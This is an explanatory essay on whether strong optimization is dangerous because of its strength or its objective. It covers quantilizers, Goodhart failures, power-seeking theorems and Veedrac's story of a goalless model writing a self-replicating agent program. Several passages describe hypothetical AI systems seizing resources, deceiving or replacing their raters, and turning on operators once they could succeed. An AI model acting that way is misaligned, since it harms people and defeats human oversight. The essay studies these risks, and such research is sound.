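# Whether the danger of strong optimization lies in its strength or in its objective

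## What optimization strength, a proxy and a mild optimizer are

In AI research, optimization means selecting actions or plans for their score on some measure. A chess program that examines millions of positions and plays the move with the best evaluation is an optimizer, and so is a company that interviews fifty people and hires the one with the best references. Many researchers who study the risks of very capable AI systems think that strong optimization could do great harm, but they disagree about why. On the strength view, a strong enough search is dangerous whatever objective people give it. On the proxy view, strong search is dangerous only because, and to the extent that, its objective is wrong. One proposed safeguard is to build "mild optimizers", systems that deliberately search less hard. A common objection is that they are too weak to achieve anything large safely, and what follows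 from that objection depends on which view is right.

An everyday case helps with the vocabulary. Suppose a city must choose one teacher for a new classroom from 1,000 applicants. It cannot observe how much good each of them would do the pupils, so it goes by the average test score, out of 100, of each applicant's previous classes. (The example grows out of an exchange in the comments under Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), a forum post about a design that comes up below.)

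### Strength as rarity

Without any selection, the city would draw a name from the pool at random. The pool, with every applicant equally likely, is the base distribution, which is the distribution of actions from which selection starts. For an AI system, the actions might be plans, and the base distribution might be the plans a person could come up with, weighted by how likely a person is to come up with each. The tail of the base distribution is the small share of it with the most extreme scores.

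Optimization strength is how far a selection process moves the outcome from what would have happened without it. The usual gauge is how rare the selected outcome was beforehand. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave a recipe for turning rarity into a number. Take every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved, work out what fraction of the whole space these outcomes make up, take the reciprocal of that fraction, and take the logarithm to base 2. An outcome at the edge of the top fraction q therefore has a strength of

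log₂(1/q) bits.

Each bit halves the field. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. That person has exerted 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least that good. Ten halvings leave one in 1,024, so the best of the city's 1,000 applicants represents about 10 bits. One in a million is about 20 bits and one in a billion about 30. Tripling the bits from 10 to 30 therefore makes the outcome about a million times rarer.

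The measure depends on the base distribution. Yudkowsky's fuller account, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), defines the quantity as the improbability of an event "in the absence of optimization", so somebody has to decide what would happen without optimization. If an agency had already screened out the weakest 900 applicants, choosing the same top teacher would count for under 7 bits. The measure also uses only ranks, so the best applicant is worth 10 bits whether she beats the runner-up by a tenth of a point or by thirty points. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for the size of the gaps and does not find a satisfactory one. The most natural candidate can be pushed as low as one likes by adding to the list an imaginary, terrible outcome that never happens. The measure also ignores effort. Yudkowsky would divide strength by the resources spent, and he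 calls the result something closer to intelligence. He also concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, but rough ones are enough for the arguments here, which depend on the difference between one in a hundred and one in a billion.

When a system shifts the probabilities of many actions at once, a related quantity, KL divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over actions drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. Language model developers use it during training to keep a model near its starting point. If a selection process keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution and leaves the relative odds within that fraction unchanged, every surviving action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log₂(1/q) bits, the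 same number as above.

### True value and the score that stands in for it

The definitions so far apply whether or not the city is selecting for the right thing. True value is how good an outcome is, all things considered, by the standards of the people the system serves. In this example, it is how much good the teacher does the children. The proxy is the score the system optimizes, which here is past test results. Proxy error is the proxy score minus the true value of the same action.

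Proxy errors come in different kinds. One applicant spent five years at a selective school, where her classes averaged 75, but her teaching is worth 60, so her proxy error is 15 points. Hiring her would be disappointing but would harm nobody. Another applicant's classes averaged 84 because he corrected their answer sheets after the exam. His pupils learn little and get placed in courses they cannot follow, and the city, if it knew, would count the damage as 100 points. This damage is a hidden cost, meaning harm that an action does but the proxy does not measure, and it brings his true value down to −16. A proxy can also be too low. A teacher who gets children reading for pleasure may be worth far more than her classes' middling results.

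Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. Test scores may be a decent guide to good teaching across all teachers, but the ten with the highest scores are likely to include a disproportionate number who were lucky or dishonest, because luck and dishonesty can also raise scores. How bad this gets depends on how often the measure has very large errors. A quantity is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, as with the errors of a kitchen scale, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, as with earthquake losses. Whether a limit on KL divergence protects against a flawed proxy depends partly on whether the proxy's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

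### Searching less hard

Mild optimization is any design that deliberately stops short of finding the highest-scoring action. Taylor and her co-authors (2016), in a survey of open problems in AI safety, describe the aim as systems that "don't optimize more than they have to". As precedents, they cite programmers who limit how many moves ahead a chess game looks so that a casual player has a chance, and engineers who stop training a model early so that it does not fit its data too closely. Many AI systems were mild only because they were not capable of more, and they warn that this kind of mildness fades as systems improve. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the standard example of an AI system that is told to paint one car pink, does so, and stops.

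It is hard to get a system to stop. One obvious approach is satisficing, where the system accepts any plan that clears a threshold, but this only rules out plans that achieve too little. Taylor and her co-authors imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would clear the threshold. Arbital notes that a satisficer might even replace itself with a maximizer, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action, because that would also be good enough.

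Jessica Taylor's own proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, is the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works in four steps:

1. Fix a base distribution over actions, for instance the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
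2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the base distribution, counting by probability rather than by number of actions.
4. Pick an action at random from what is left, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution.

With q = 0.01, the city keeps its ten highest-scoring applicants and picks one at random. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets whatever probability remains. In a pool of 250, the top 1% is two and a half people, so the top two applicants each get a 40% chance and the third gets 20%. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution contains.

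The last step uses a lottery instead of hiring the top scorer so that the city doesn't stake everything on one action that might be the bad one. The lottery also addresses the satisficer's tendency to hand the job to a maximizer, because if people rarely build maximizers during ordinary tasks, a quantilizer will rarely build one either. This kind of mildness can require a lot of computation. Jermyn points out in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the straightforward way to approximate a quantilizer is to sample many actions from the base distribution and return the best. Ten bits of strength then require about a thousand samples, and thirty bits about a billion. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

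### The 1/q guarantee

A short proof makes the quantilizer useful as a theoretical tool. In the proof, p(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is its hidden cost.

An action below the cut has Q(a) = 0. An action above the cut has Q(a) = p(a)/q, because the quantilizer has thrown away everything except a fraction q of the probability and must scale up the remainder until it sums to 1. An action that straddles the cut gets at most this much. So for every action,

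Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now multiply both sides by the hidden cost c(a) and add up over all actions. Provided that no hidden cost is negative, the inequality survives the multiplication, and

expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution.

For q = 0.01 the factor is 100. Suppose the man who corrected the answer sheets is the only applicant with a hidden cost, and that it is 100 points. A random draw picks him one time in 1,000, so its expected hidden cost is 0.1 points. He is among the top ten scorers, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks him one time in ten. Its expected hidden cost is 10 points, 100 times that of the random draw. A maximizer is certain to hire him if his 84 is the highest score.

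With some plausible numbers for the other applicants' scores, and no other proxy errors, the whole trade looks like this:

| Method | Average proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw (q = 1) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| q = 0.1 | 68 | 1 | 67 |
| q = 0.01 | 78 | 10 | 68 |
| Top scorer (q = 0.001) | 84 | 100 | −16 |

The proxy score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the worst-case hidden cost grows tenfold at each step. An intermediate q is often a good choice, but not always. If the base distribution's average hidden cost were 1 point instead of 0.1, the guarantee at q = 0.01 would allow a loss of 100 points against a gain of 28, and the city would do better to draw from the whole pool.

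Taylor also showed that no other strategy does better on the proxy under the same ceiling on hidden cost. Suppose the city knows the average hidden cost in the pool but not which applicants carry it. A method that makes any applicant more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as a random draw would could exceed the ceiling, because that applicant might carry all of the cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies the same reasoning to a popular alternative, a system that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy and similarity to human behavior. Such a system tends to settle on one fixed action. If the space of actions is large enough, that action can have a base probability near zero, which leaves its hidden cost unbounded.

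### What the guarantee assumes

The proof uses the facts that hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is small. It doesn't depend on where the proxy fails, so the bound is the same whether the hidden cost is in the top-scoring action, spread over the top ten, or distributed in some pattern nobody has thought of. A finite average is enough, so no single action's cost needs an upper limit, contrary to a comment under Jermyn's post.

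The guarantee depends on the assumption that no hidden cost is negative. A negative hidden cost is a benefit that the proxy misses, as with the teacher who gets children reading. If one applicant does 100 points of unseen harm and another does 100 points of unseen good, their average hidden cost is zero, but selection by test scores may keep the first and discard the second. Carey extends the theorem to cover unseen benefits of limited size. If the average hidden cost is k and no action has an unseen benefit above b, the expected hidden cost is at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q, which for q = 0.01 is 100k + 99b. If unseen benefits have no limit, only plain imitation (q = 1) keeps a guarantee. In the reverse case, where harms are limited and benefits are not, Carey finds that either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

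Which case fits the real world is debatable. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey thinks that neither harms nor benefits have a realistic limit for a fully general, autonomous task, because the consequences of ordinary actions spread indefinitely. He is more hopeful about narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a human is enough and the human demonstrations reflect whatever the designers left out of the score.

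Repetition is another weakness, which MIRI lists among the limits Taylor identified. If the city hires three teachers in succession, each with q = 0.01, any particular trio can be up to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely as under random draws. So if serious harm comes only from a combination, such as three dishonest teachers who cover for one another, that harm can also be up to a million times as likely. Taylor and her co-authors say the main problem with quantilizers is finding a base distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is good enough to solve the task.

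*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) includes a small simulation that illustrates how fast this kind of protection can run out. The paper studies systems that generate N candidate answers, discard those that fail an automated safety check, and return the one with the highest learned score. In its toy problem, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the check, 1% are unsafe but pass anyway, and the check correctly rejects the other 60%. The learned score equals the true reward plus random error, which is much more variable for the unsafe 1%. With N = 1, about 2% of the accepted answers are unsafe. With N = 8,192, or 13 bits, 99.96% are unsafe, and the average true reward has fallen from about 0.79 to 0.20. Taking the best of N makes no candidate more than N times as likely, but for a class that holds 1% of the candidates, this bound reaches 100% at N = 100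 and no longer gives any protection. The effect depended on both a large N and unsafe candidates that passed the check, and it did not appear in control runs without such candidates.

Critics of mild optimization think the same thing happens to the quantilizer where people would most want to use it, which is to achieve a transformative outcome. This is a result large enough to change the world's situation, such as a decisive scientific or engineering advance, and ordinary human plans almost never produce one. Jermyn writes that a system that samples once from the actions of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. If one human plan in a billion would do the job, q has to be around one in a billion. The guarantee then permits a billion times the hidden cost of an ordinary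 plan, so it rules out almost nothing. An empty guarantee does not by itself lead to disaster. If the score left nothing out, every plan's hidden cost would be zero, and the guarantee would permit none. This leaves open whether, when a search that deep goes wrong, the trouble is the reach of the search or the score it used.

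## The view that strong search is dangerous whatever it is told to find

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed measuring optimization in bits and co-founded MIRI, is the best-known defender of the strength view. In 2021 he debated the dangers of AI in writing with two other safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Ngo hoped that AI systems could help with alignment research, the study of how to get AI to do what people intend, before they became dangerous. He thought such systems might understand a subject very well without being much inclined to pursue goals in the world. When Shah summarized this hope, Yudkowsky replied that systems able to do such research would be dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", whatever method they used. In his view, no system could do world-saving work and still be weak enough to be safe.

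Ngo had also suggested a system that only writes down plans for people to read. Yudkowsky thought this might be a little safer, but not by much, because a plan leads to the same outcome whoever carries it out. He thought the danger lay in "how hard the agent has to work to come up with the plan". He joked that he could easily build a safe planner that prints the advice to go and save the world, which is harmless because no work went into it. Finding a plan that would succeed, and that people had failed to find for themselves, requires a search through many possible actions and their consequences.

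To set psychology aside, he asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine has no thoughts or motives and emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If those outputs are instructions for tiny machines that kill the programmers, it emits them. On his account, that killing the programmers would result in more paperclips is a fact about the world, not about the time machine.

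John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point in a conversation that Raemon (2022) paraphrases in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans achieve nothing. Of those that would work, he thinks most involve acquiring resources, and most of these do so in ways that are bad for people. This is so before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", though people look for it in the AI that decides and acts. An honest system that only answers questions would have to draw on the same list.

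### A very good answer to a question about paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) gives the most detailed story of this kind, about a language model with none of the features that usually worry people about AI. The model has no goals and no memory from one use to the next. It is limited to the equivalent of about ten seconds of thought, and it has no information about which computer it runs on. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

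The model can give this answer without a hidden motive. Its training made it good at answering questions, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. But the program, unlike the model, is a simple agent, because it has a goal and takes actions to reach it. In the story, the user reads the code and doesn't run it. Veedrac suggests that if the user had run it, the program might have crashed, or sent thousands of emails and placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model writes code to fix the poor coordination among all these programs. Later copies improve on that code, and a self-improving system spreads across every machine it can reach, even though the underlying model is no smarter than it was at the start.

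Restrictions don't help much. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling another model. If people say they are building a factory and only want advice, it helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which would kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong instructions. If they ask only for improvements to existing technology, its suggestions make computers so much better that someone else builds a dangerous AI. Agents are the "teeth" of the title, a tool that very good answers tend to use. The "tiger" is optimality, or being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous things achievable.

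Yudkowsky's version puts search at the center, but Veedrac's model doesn't search for anything when it answers. The only search took place during training, which rewarded good predictions of ordinary text. Veedrac is concerned with how good the output is, however the system produced it. The rarity measure doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it doesn't count effort.

Readers raised several objections in the comments under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. One thought that Veedrac had started from an intuition, built explanations around it and then phrased the result as an argument. The same reader also rejected the idea that agency is independent of optimization power, which another commenter had offered as a summary and Veedrac had accepted. The reader called it clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms, arguing that people have to think while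 they carry out a plan as well as beforehand, so the skills of planning and acting can't be neatly separated. Veedrac answered that the program in the story works out each step as it goes, and that being able to suggest a good next action is still different from taking it. Someone else doubted that a model with no conception of itself would notice that it was part of a badly coordinated agent, and Veedrac replied that the prompts could include that information.

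Veedrac's replies are reasonable, but the complaint about intuition is fair too. The story describes a long chain of events, each leading to the next. It makes a good case that a system without goals can produce one that has them, but it gives no reason to think this is likely, and nothing happens in the version where the user behaves sensibly.

### Separating the claims

These arguments contain three claims that need different evidence. The first is that powerful plans contain dangerous steps, whoever made them. The second is that strong search selects rare actions, which nobody has tested. The third is that strong search creates further optimizers, as happened with the question about paperclips.

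A comment under Raemon's post gives a general reason to expect further optimizers. A biologist who tried to write down in advance how to respond to every possible result of every experiment would need an impossibly long document, most of it about results that never occur. The plan "do the experiments and respond sensibly" is much shorter, but it includes something that reasons, and people who follow the plan depend on what that reasoner is aiming at. Both here and in the worry that training may produce systems that come to pursue goals of their own, the trouble comes from the new optimizer's goal, so this claim gives little support to the view that the goal makes no difference. The other two claims support the strength view more.

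### Why effective plans tend to gather resources

More money, more computing power and more time in operation would help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky's standard illustration, which he repeats in an essay for MIRI, is a system that maximizes the number of paperclips. It isn't hostile to people, but they are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. It would also get more paperclips in the end by improving itself, gaining control of resources and seeming friendly until it was almost certain to win.

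Wentworth adds a reason to expect such plans to be bad for people. Human values take much more information to specify than a simple instruction like "gain resources", so plans that gain resources by any available means far outnumber plans that gain them while respecting everything people care about.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the resource argument for Markov decision processes, standard mathematical models in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Power here means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes.

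Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, suppose that the video game Pac-Man can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, each of which is a different goal. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a piece of fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that always picks the most valuable ending stays alive under four of the six goals. It does this without a survival instinct, because Pac-Man survives in two of the three endings. If going right led to 500 times as many endings as going left, it would be the better choice under at least 500 times as many goals.

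### The tendency does not require optimality

Turner and Tadepalli then replace the assumption that the agent picks the best ending with a property they call retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if, for every goal that leads it to the ghost, rearranging the goal's values gives at least one goal that leads it to the fruit. Many kinds of agent are retargetable, including those that pick the worst ending, accept any ending above a threshold, draw a few endings at random and take the best, or ignore their goal and pick at random, as well as quantilizers over a uniform base distribution. An agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever its goal, is not retargetable.

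These different agents survive equally often on average because each ending has each value in two of the six assignments. An agent that responds only to the values therefore chooses each ending a third of the time on average, and so survives two thirds of the time. A maximizer survives under four assignments and dies under two. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 always survives under the two assignments where death is worth 0 and survives half the time under the other four, which also averages to two thirds. An agent that picks at random among all the endings has a two-thirds chance of surviving under every assignment.

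This supports the strength view's claim that the danger doesn't depend on a particular goal or kind of agent. But it counts against the idea that extremity is the cause. In the Pac-Man example, the tendency to stay alive is exactly as large at zero bits of optimization as for a perfect maximizer, because it depends on how many endings follow from staying alive and how many from dying, not on the strength of the selection.

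Strength does matter, because an agent has to be capable of gaining power before its tendency to do so is relevant. The example takes this capability for granted, since this Pac-Man can reach any of the three endings just by choosing it. A program that pressed buttons at random wouldn't get far in a harder game. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many traps and few rewards that AI systems found notoriously difficult. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods make it possible to steer an agent toward more outcomes by changing its reward, and that this increases the tendency to seek power.

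The result for quantilizers is also limited, because it assumes a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability. Taylor proposed starting from the actions that people take, and people seldom try to seize control of anything very large. That base distribution isn't symmetrical, so the counting argument doesn't apply. A quantilizer could still go wrong at a very small q if nearly all of the highest-scoring plans involved seizing control, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

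Counting how many goals favor power is an uncertain guide to real systems, since nobody picks an AI's goal by shuffling values at random. Thorstad (2026) argues more broadly, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that showing power would help with most goals does not show that agents would pursue it, let alone pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he notes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires that agents would pursue power that far, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems establish this.

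As evidence that AI systems can have scruples of this kind, Thorstad reports that he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. A chat with an old model is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do when it acted. The bank robbery is the better argument. Wentworth might answer that his list contains no agent and so nobody with scruples, but he ranks the plans on it by how likely they are to work. If he ranked them by everything that a decent person cares about, the plans that seize resources at other people's expense would drop to the bottom. The claim that powerful plans are full of dangerous steps is most convincing for rankings that leave such things out. This is close to Shah's reply to Yudkowsky in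 2021 that this kind of reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it aims at a bad goal.

### Why rare plans are untested

People have tried ordinary plans many times, and civilization's survival is some evidence that the hidden harm from these plans is small on average. The quantilizer's guarantee relies on that average being small. If only one human plan in a billion resembles the plan that a search has found, there may be no record of how such plans turn out.

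Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI gives several reasons why testing won't fill the gap. A failed test of a system capable of killing everyone could leave nobody to try again, so developers have to test weaker systems. What they learn may not apply to stronger systems, which have options that weaker ones lack. For example, a system might have reason to turn on its operators only once it could expect to succeed, so the problem would first appear when it was too late to fix. Developers can't rehearse the task itself either, because a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would do too much harm. Yudkowsky concludes that people have to get the essentials right on the "first critical try", and says that most of the danger comes from this requirement.

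People could instead read the plan before they act on it. Yudkowsky thinks this check fails for any plan powerful enough to matter. If people can work out everything a plan would do, the AI that wrote it is much weaker than they are in that domain. He compares this to showing thirteenth-century engineers the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know.

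Yudkowsky's point seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can take a very long time to split a large number into its prime factors, but anyone with a calculator can multiply the factors back together. His point holds better for plans whose effects pass through the whole of society or the natural world, because no simple calculation can check those plans.

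The argument so far shows only that rare plans are unknown, and unknown plans may be harmless. A commenter under Veedrac's post argues that extreme outcomes are bad by default. Human life depends on many quantities staying within narrow ranges, such as the oxygen in the air, sunlight at ground level and the virulence of viruses. The present world isn't strongly optimized for anything, so optimizing it very hard for one thing, even an oxygen level of exactly 21.45600 percent, would mean pushing it far from its current state. The commenter thinks the result should look like a random draw from all the states the Earth could be in, and people could survive in very few of those.

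The random draw is the weak step in this argument. A search for a high score on one quantity favors disturbing others only if that raises the score. Opticians, for example, have polished telescope mirrors extremely smooth without altering the atmosphere. Veedrac replies that pushing one quantity to an extreme usually makes others extreme too, as a baseball at extreme speed would also give off extreme radiation. This reply is convincing near the limits of physics, but less so for the extremes a useful task would require, such as a very effective drug.

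### Rarity depends on the starting point

More bits of optimization often don't mean more danger, which is evidence that extremity isn't the cause of the danger. Picking the string with the most ones from a billion random strings of 100 zeros and ones takes about 30 bits of optimization, as much as picking the best of a billion plans. The chosen string will have about 80 ones, while a typical string has 50, and picking it harms nobody. An officer who chooses between two buttons, one of which launches a missile, exerts only one bit of optimization but can do great harm.

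The number of bits also depends on the base distribution. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky raised the idea of going back to the sixteenth century and asking for an mRNA vaccine, though he was making a different point. No physician of the time would have come up with one even in a billion attempts, but modern vaccine companies design them routinely, and the vaccine would have the same effect on a patient in either case.

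The quantilizer's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that the highest-scoring plan does an amount of hidden harm H, and that the other plans do none. If the base distribution produces this plan one time in a billion, a quantilizer is certain to choose it only when q is as low as one in a billion. If a better base distribution produces it one time in a hundred, q = 0.01 is low enough. The multiplier in the guarantee falls from a billion to 100, but the plan's share of the base distribution's average hidden harm rises from a billionth of H to a hundredth of H, so the expected harm is H both times. With the better base distribution, the plan is just as dangerous, but more of the danger comes from the base distribution and less from the search.

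Defenders of the strength view could choose one base distribution, such as the plans people have carried out so far. A plan's rarity would then roughly measure how little experience people have with it, which is relevant to its danger. But rarity still wouldn't separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones, since nobody has seen the harmless winning string of zeros and ones before either.

Another of Veedrac's commenters raised a related objection, this time to Veedrac's claim that training gave the model in the story "a small sliver of general optimality". The commenter called general optimality a fake concept because no compression program can shrink every book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of all possible books, so how good a program is depends on which books matter. Veedrac answered that this would be a problem only in a world where all observations were unrelated,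 and that in the real world a system can be better across a wide range of tasks. That seems right about ability, and it is a fair defense of the word "general". But it also means that a very good system is always very good at some range of things, which may or may not include anything dangerous.

### Effect on the world as the measure

Defenders of the strength view can reply that what matters is how much a plan would change the world, not how rare the plan is, and several say something like this when pressed. One reader told Veedrac that most extremely optimized outputs are benign. The reader's example was measuring a piece of wood to within an atom, which produces a number on paper, even if the measuring equipment would be dangerous. Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, but said this is because the domain leaves so little room for anything else. A dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram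 is harmless for the same reason. The danger starts when a search covers a broad domain, such as everything a person could build or every program a computer could run. Veedrac thinks that even a book would end the world if it were optimized enough.

Readers of Raemon's post arrived at a similar distinction. One reran Wentworth's argument, replacing curing cancer with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it is plainly wrong about chess, since chess programs search for winning plans without seizing resources. Another reader suggested that the risk depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. This reader thought a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas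 founding a company is hard and closely tied to the rest of the world.

Others replied that winning at chess is a safe goal only for weak systems, because a powerful enough one would find ways to win that have little to do with chess, such as drugging the grandmaster. But a chess engine considers only legal moves, so it can't drug anyone however deeply it searches. A general system asked to win at chess has other options. This suggests that the range of options matters at least as much as the depth of the search.

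Yudkowsky made the same concession in 2021. He said that if aliens promised to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of one very hard theorem, an AI that found the proof by "sheer depth of search" would be a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. He doesn't expect such an offer, and in his essay for MIRI he argues that no task as isolated as proving a theorem would stop other developers from building an AI that kills everyone. His example of an act that would stop them is destroying every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to indicate how powerful a system would have to be.

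Restated in these terms, the view is that a search is dangerous if it is strong enough to find plans that would change the world a great deal and is free to choose them. This is more plausible than the original view, but it concedes that strength alone is not enough, because a very deep search in a closed domain is harmless. It also concedes that a plan found by strong search would be just as dangerous if somebody guessed it or a mild optimizer chose it.

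The claim also has to be narrowed from all objectives to most objectives. A plan that ended a pandemic would change the world a great deal, and most people would be glad of it. To show that large effects tend to be harmful, its proponents still need the argument that effective plans tend to gather resources at people's expense. That argument is strongest when the ranking of plans leaves out what people care about.

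In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues at length from flawed proxies as well as from strength. A system that optimizes a reward signal can raise it by deceiving or replacing the people who give the reward. Human raters make systematic errors, and he thinks a system that perfectly maximized their ratings would kill them. He also describes a system that would pursue exactly what people would want if they thought it through, which he says would be safe to leave in charge of the future. But he thinks this goal is far too complicated for anyone to get right on the first try. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

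## The view that strong search is dangerous only when its objective is wrong

In their 2021 exchange, Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require careful reasoning about consequences, that people will eventually build AI systems that produce such plans, and that this is frightening. But he blamed bad goals for the danger, and he saw a real chance that AI systems would end up with goals good enough to avoid a catastrophe, even if developers put little effort into alignment.

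The short forum post *Optimization & AI Risk* describes a superintelligent genie that, if asked to keep someone safe, would probably lock them in a white room with soft walls. The post presents this as a reason to be wary of optimizing too hard, even for one's own goals. On the proxy view, though, the person wanted to be safe and free but asked only for safety, and a genie that pushed just as hard for both would not build the room. The post acknowledges in a footnote that the goal may be at fault, and settles on "a bit of both".

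### How search finds mistakes

Yudkowsky himself made one of the best arguments for the proxy view. He coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* starts with an auction for an item worth $10 to everyone. Each bidder's guess is as likely to be too high as too low, but the winner is probably someone who guessed too high. An agent that estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has the same problem. Even if its estimates are right on average, the action it picks is probably one it has overrated.

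Such an agent also tends to choose actions it knows little about. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five others lose $20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. If the errors follow a bell curve, a losing action has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. The highest estimate among the losing actions is $96 on average.

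An AI system that optimizes a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates how good an outcome is, even without any intent to cheat. A more powerful system searches more places and can exploit smaller errors. On this view, a stronger search would do no extra damage if the proxy had no errors.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, gives a numerical example in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, the number you keep will be above 0.499 about 51% of the time. With a thousand numbers this rises to about 93%, and with a million it is practically certain. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes the number kept from a million practically certain to be near 0 instead. The small change in the objective hardly affects a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one. Garrabrant concludes that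 AI alignment needs a mathematician's standard of precision.

The error in this example does little harm, even though it puts the answer at the wrong end of the range. Suppose people want the number between 0 and 1 that is furthest from 0.501, but the system uses 0.499. It picks a number near 1, which is about 0.499 away from 0.501, only 0.002 less than the greatest distance available. More generally, if a proxy is never wrong by more than e, the action with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best one available, however strong the search, because the proxy can overrate the chosen action by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e.

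So a strong search can end in disaster only if the proxy is badly wrong about some action within reach. A small mistake in defining the objective can cause such an error. The request to the genie left out one condition, but the resulting score for the white room was enormously wrong.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways selection can break the link between a proxy and a goal. These four ways depend to different degrees on how strong the selection is.

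In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose that skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in the city's applicants' test scores, and that both follow a bell curve. A teacher who scores 20 points above average is then probably about 10 points better than average, and one who scores 40 above is probably about 20 points better. Stronger selection therefore still finds better teachers, though they fall further short of their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. It may do no harm by itself, depending on the shape of the noise.

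Extremal failure is more closely tied to strength. A proxy may track the goal well in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A straight line may fit the available data but be far off beyond their range, because the true relationship is a curve. Weak selection may never reach the cases where the proxy fails, while strong selection tends to pick them if their proxy scores are high.

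Causal failure happens when acting on a measure changes its relationship to the goal. Someone who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records without teaching them anything. Altering records takes almost no search, so causal failure depends more on how much someone interferes with the world than on how many options they compare. A strong search can still make it worse by finding more extreme ways to interfere.

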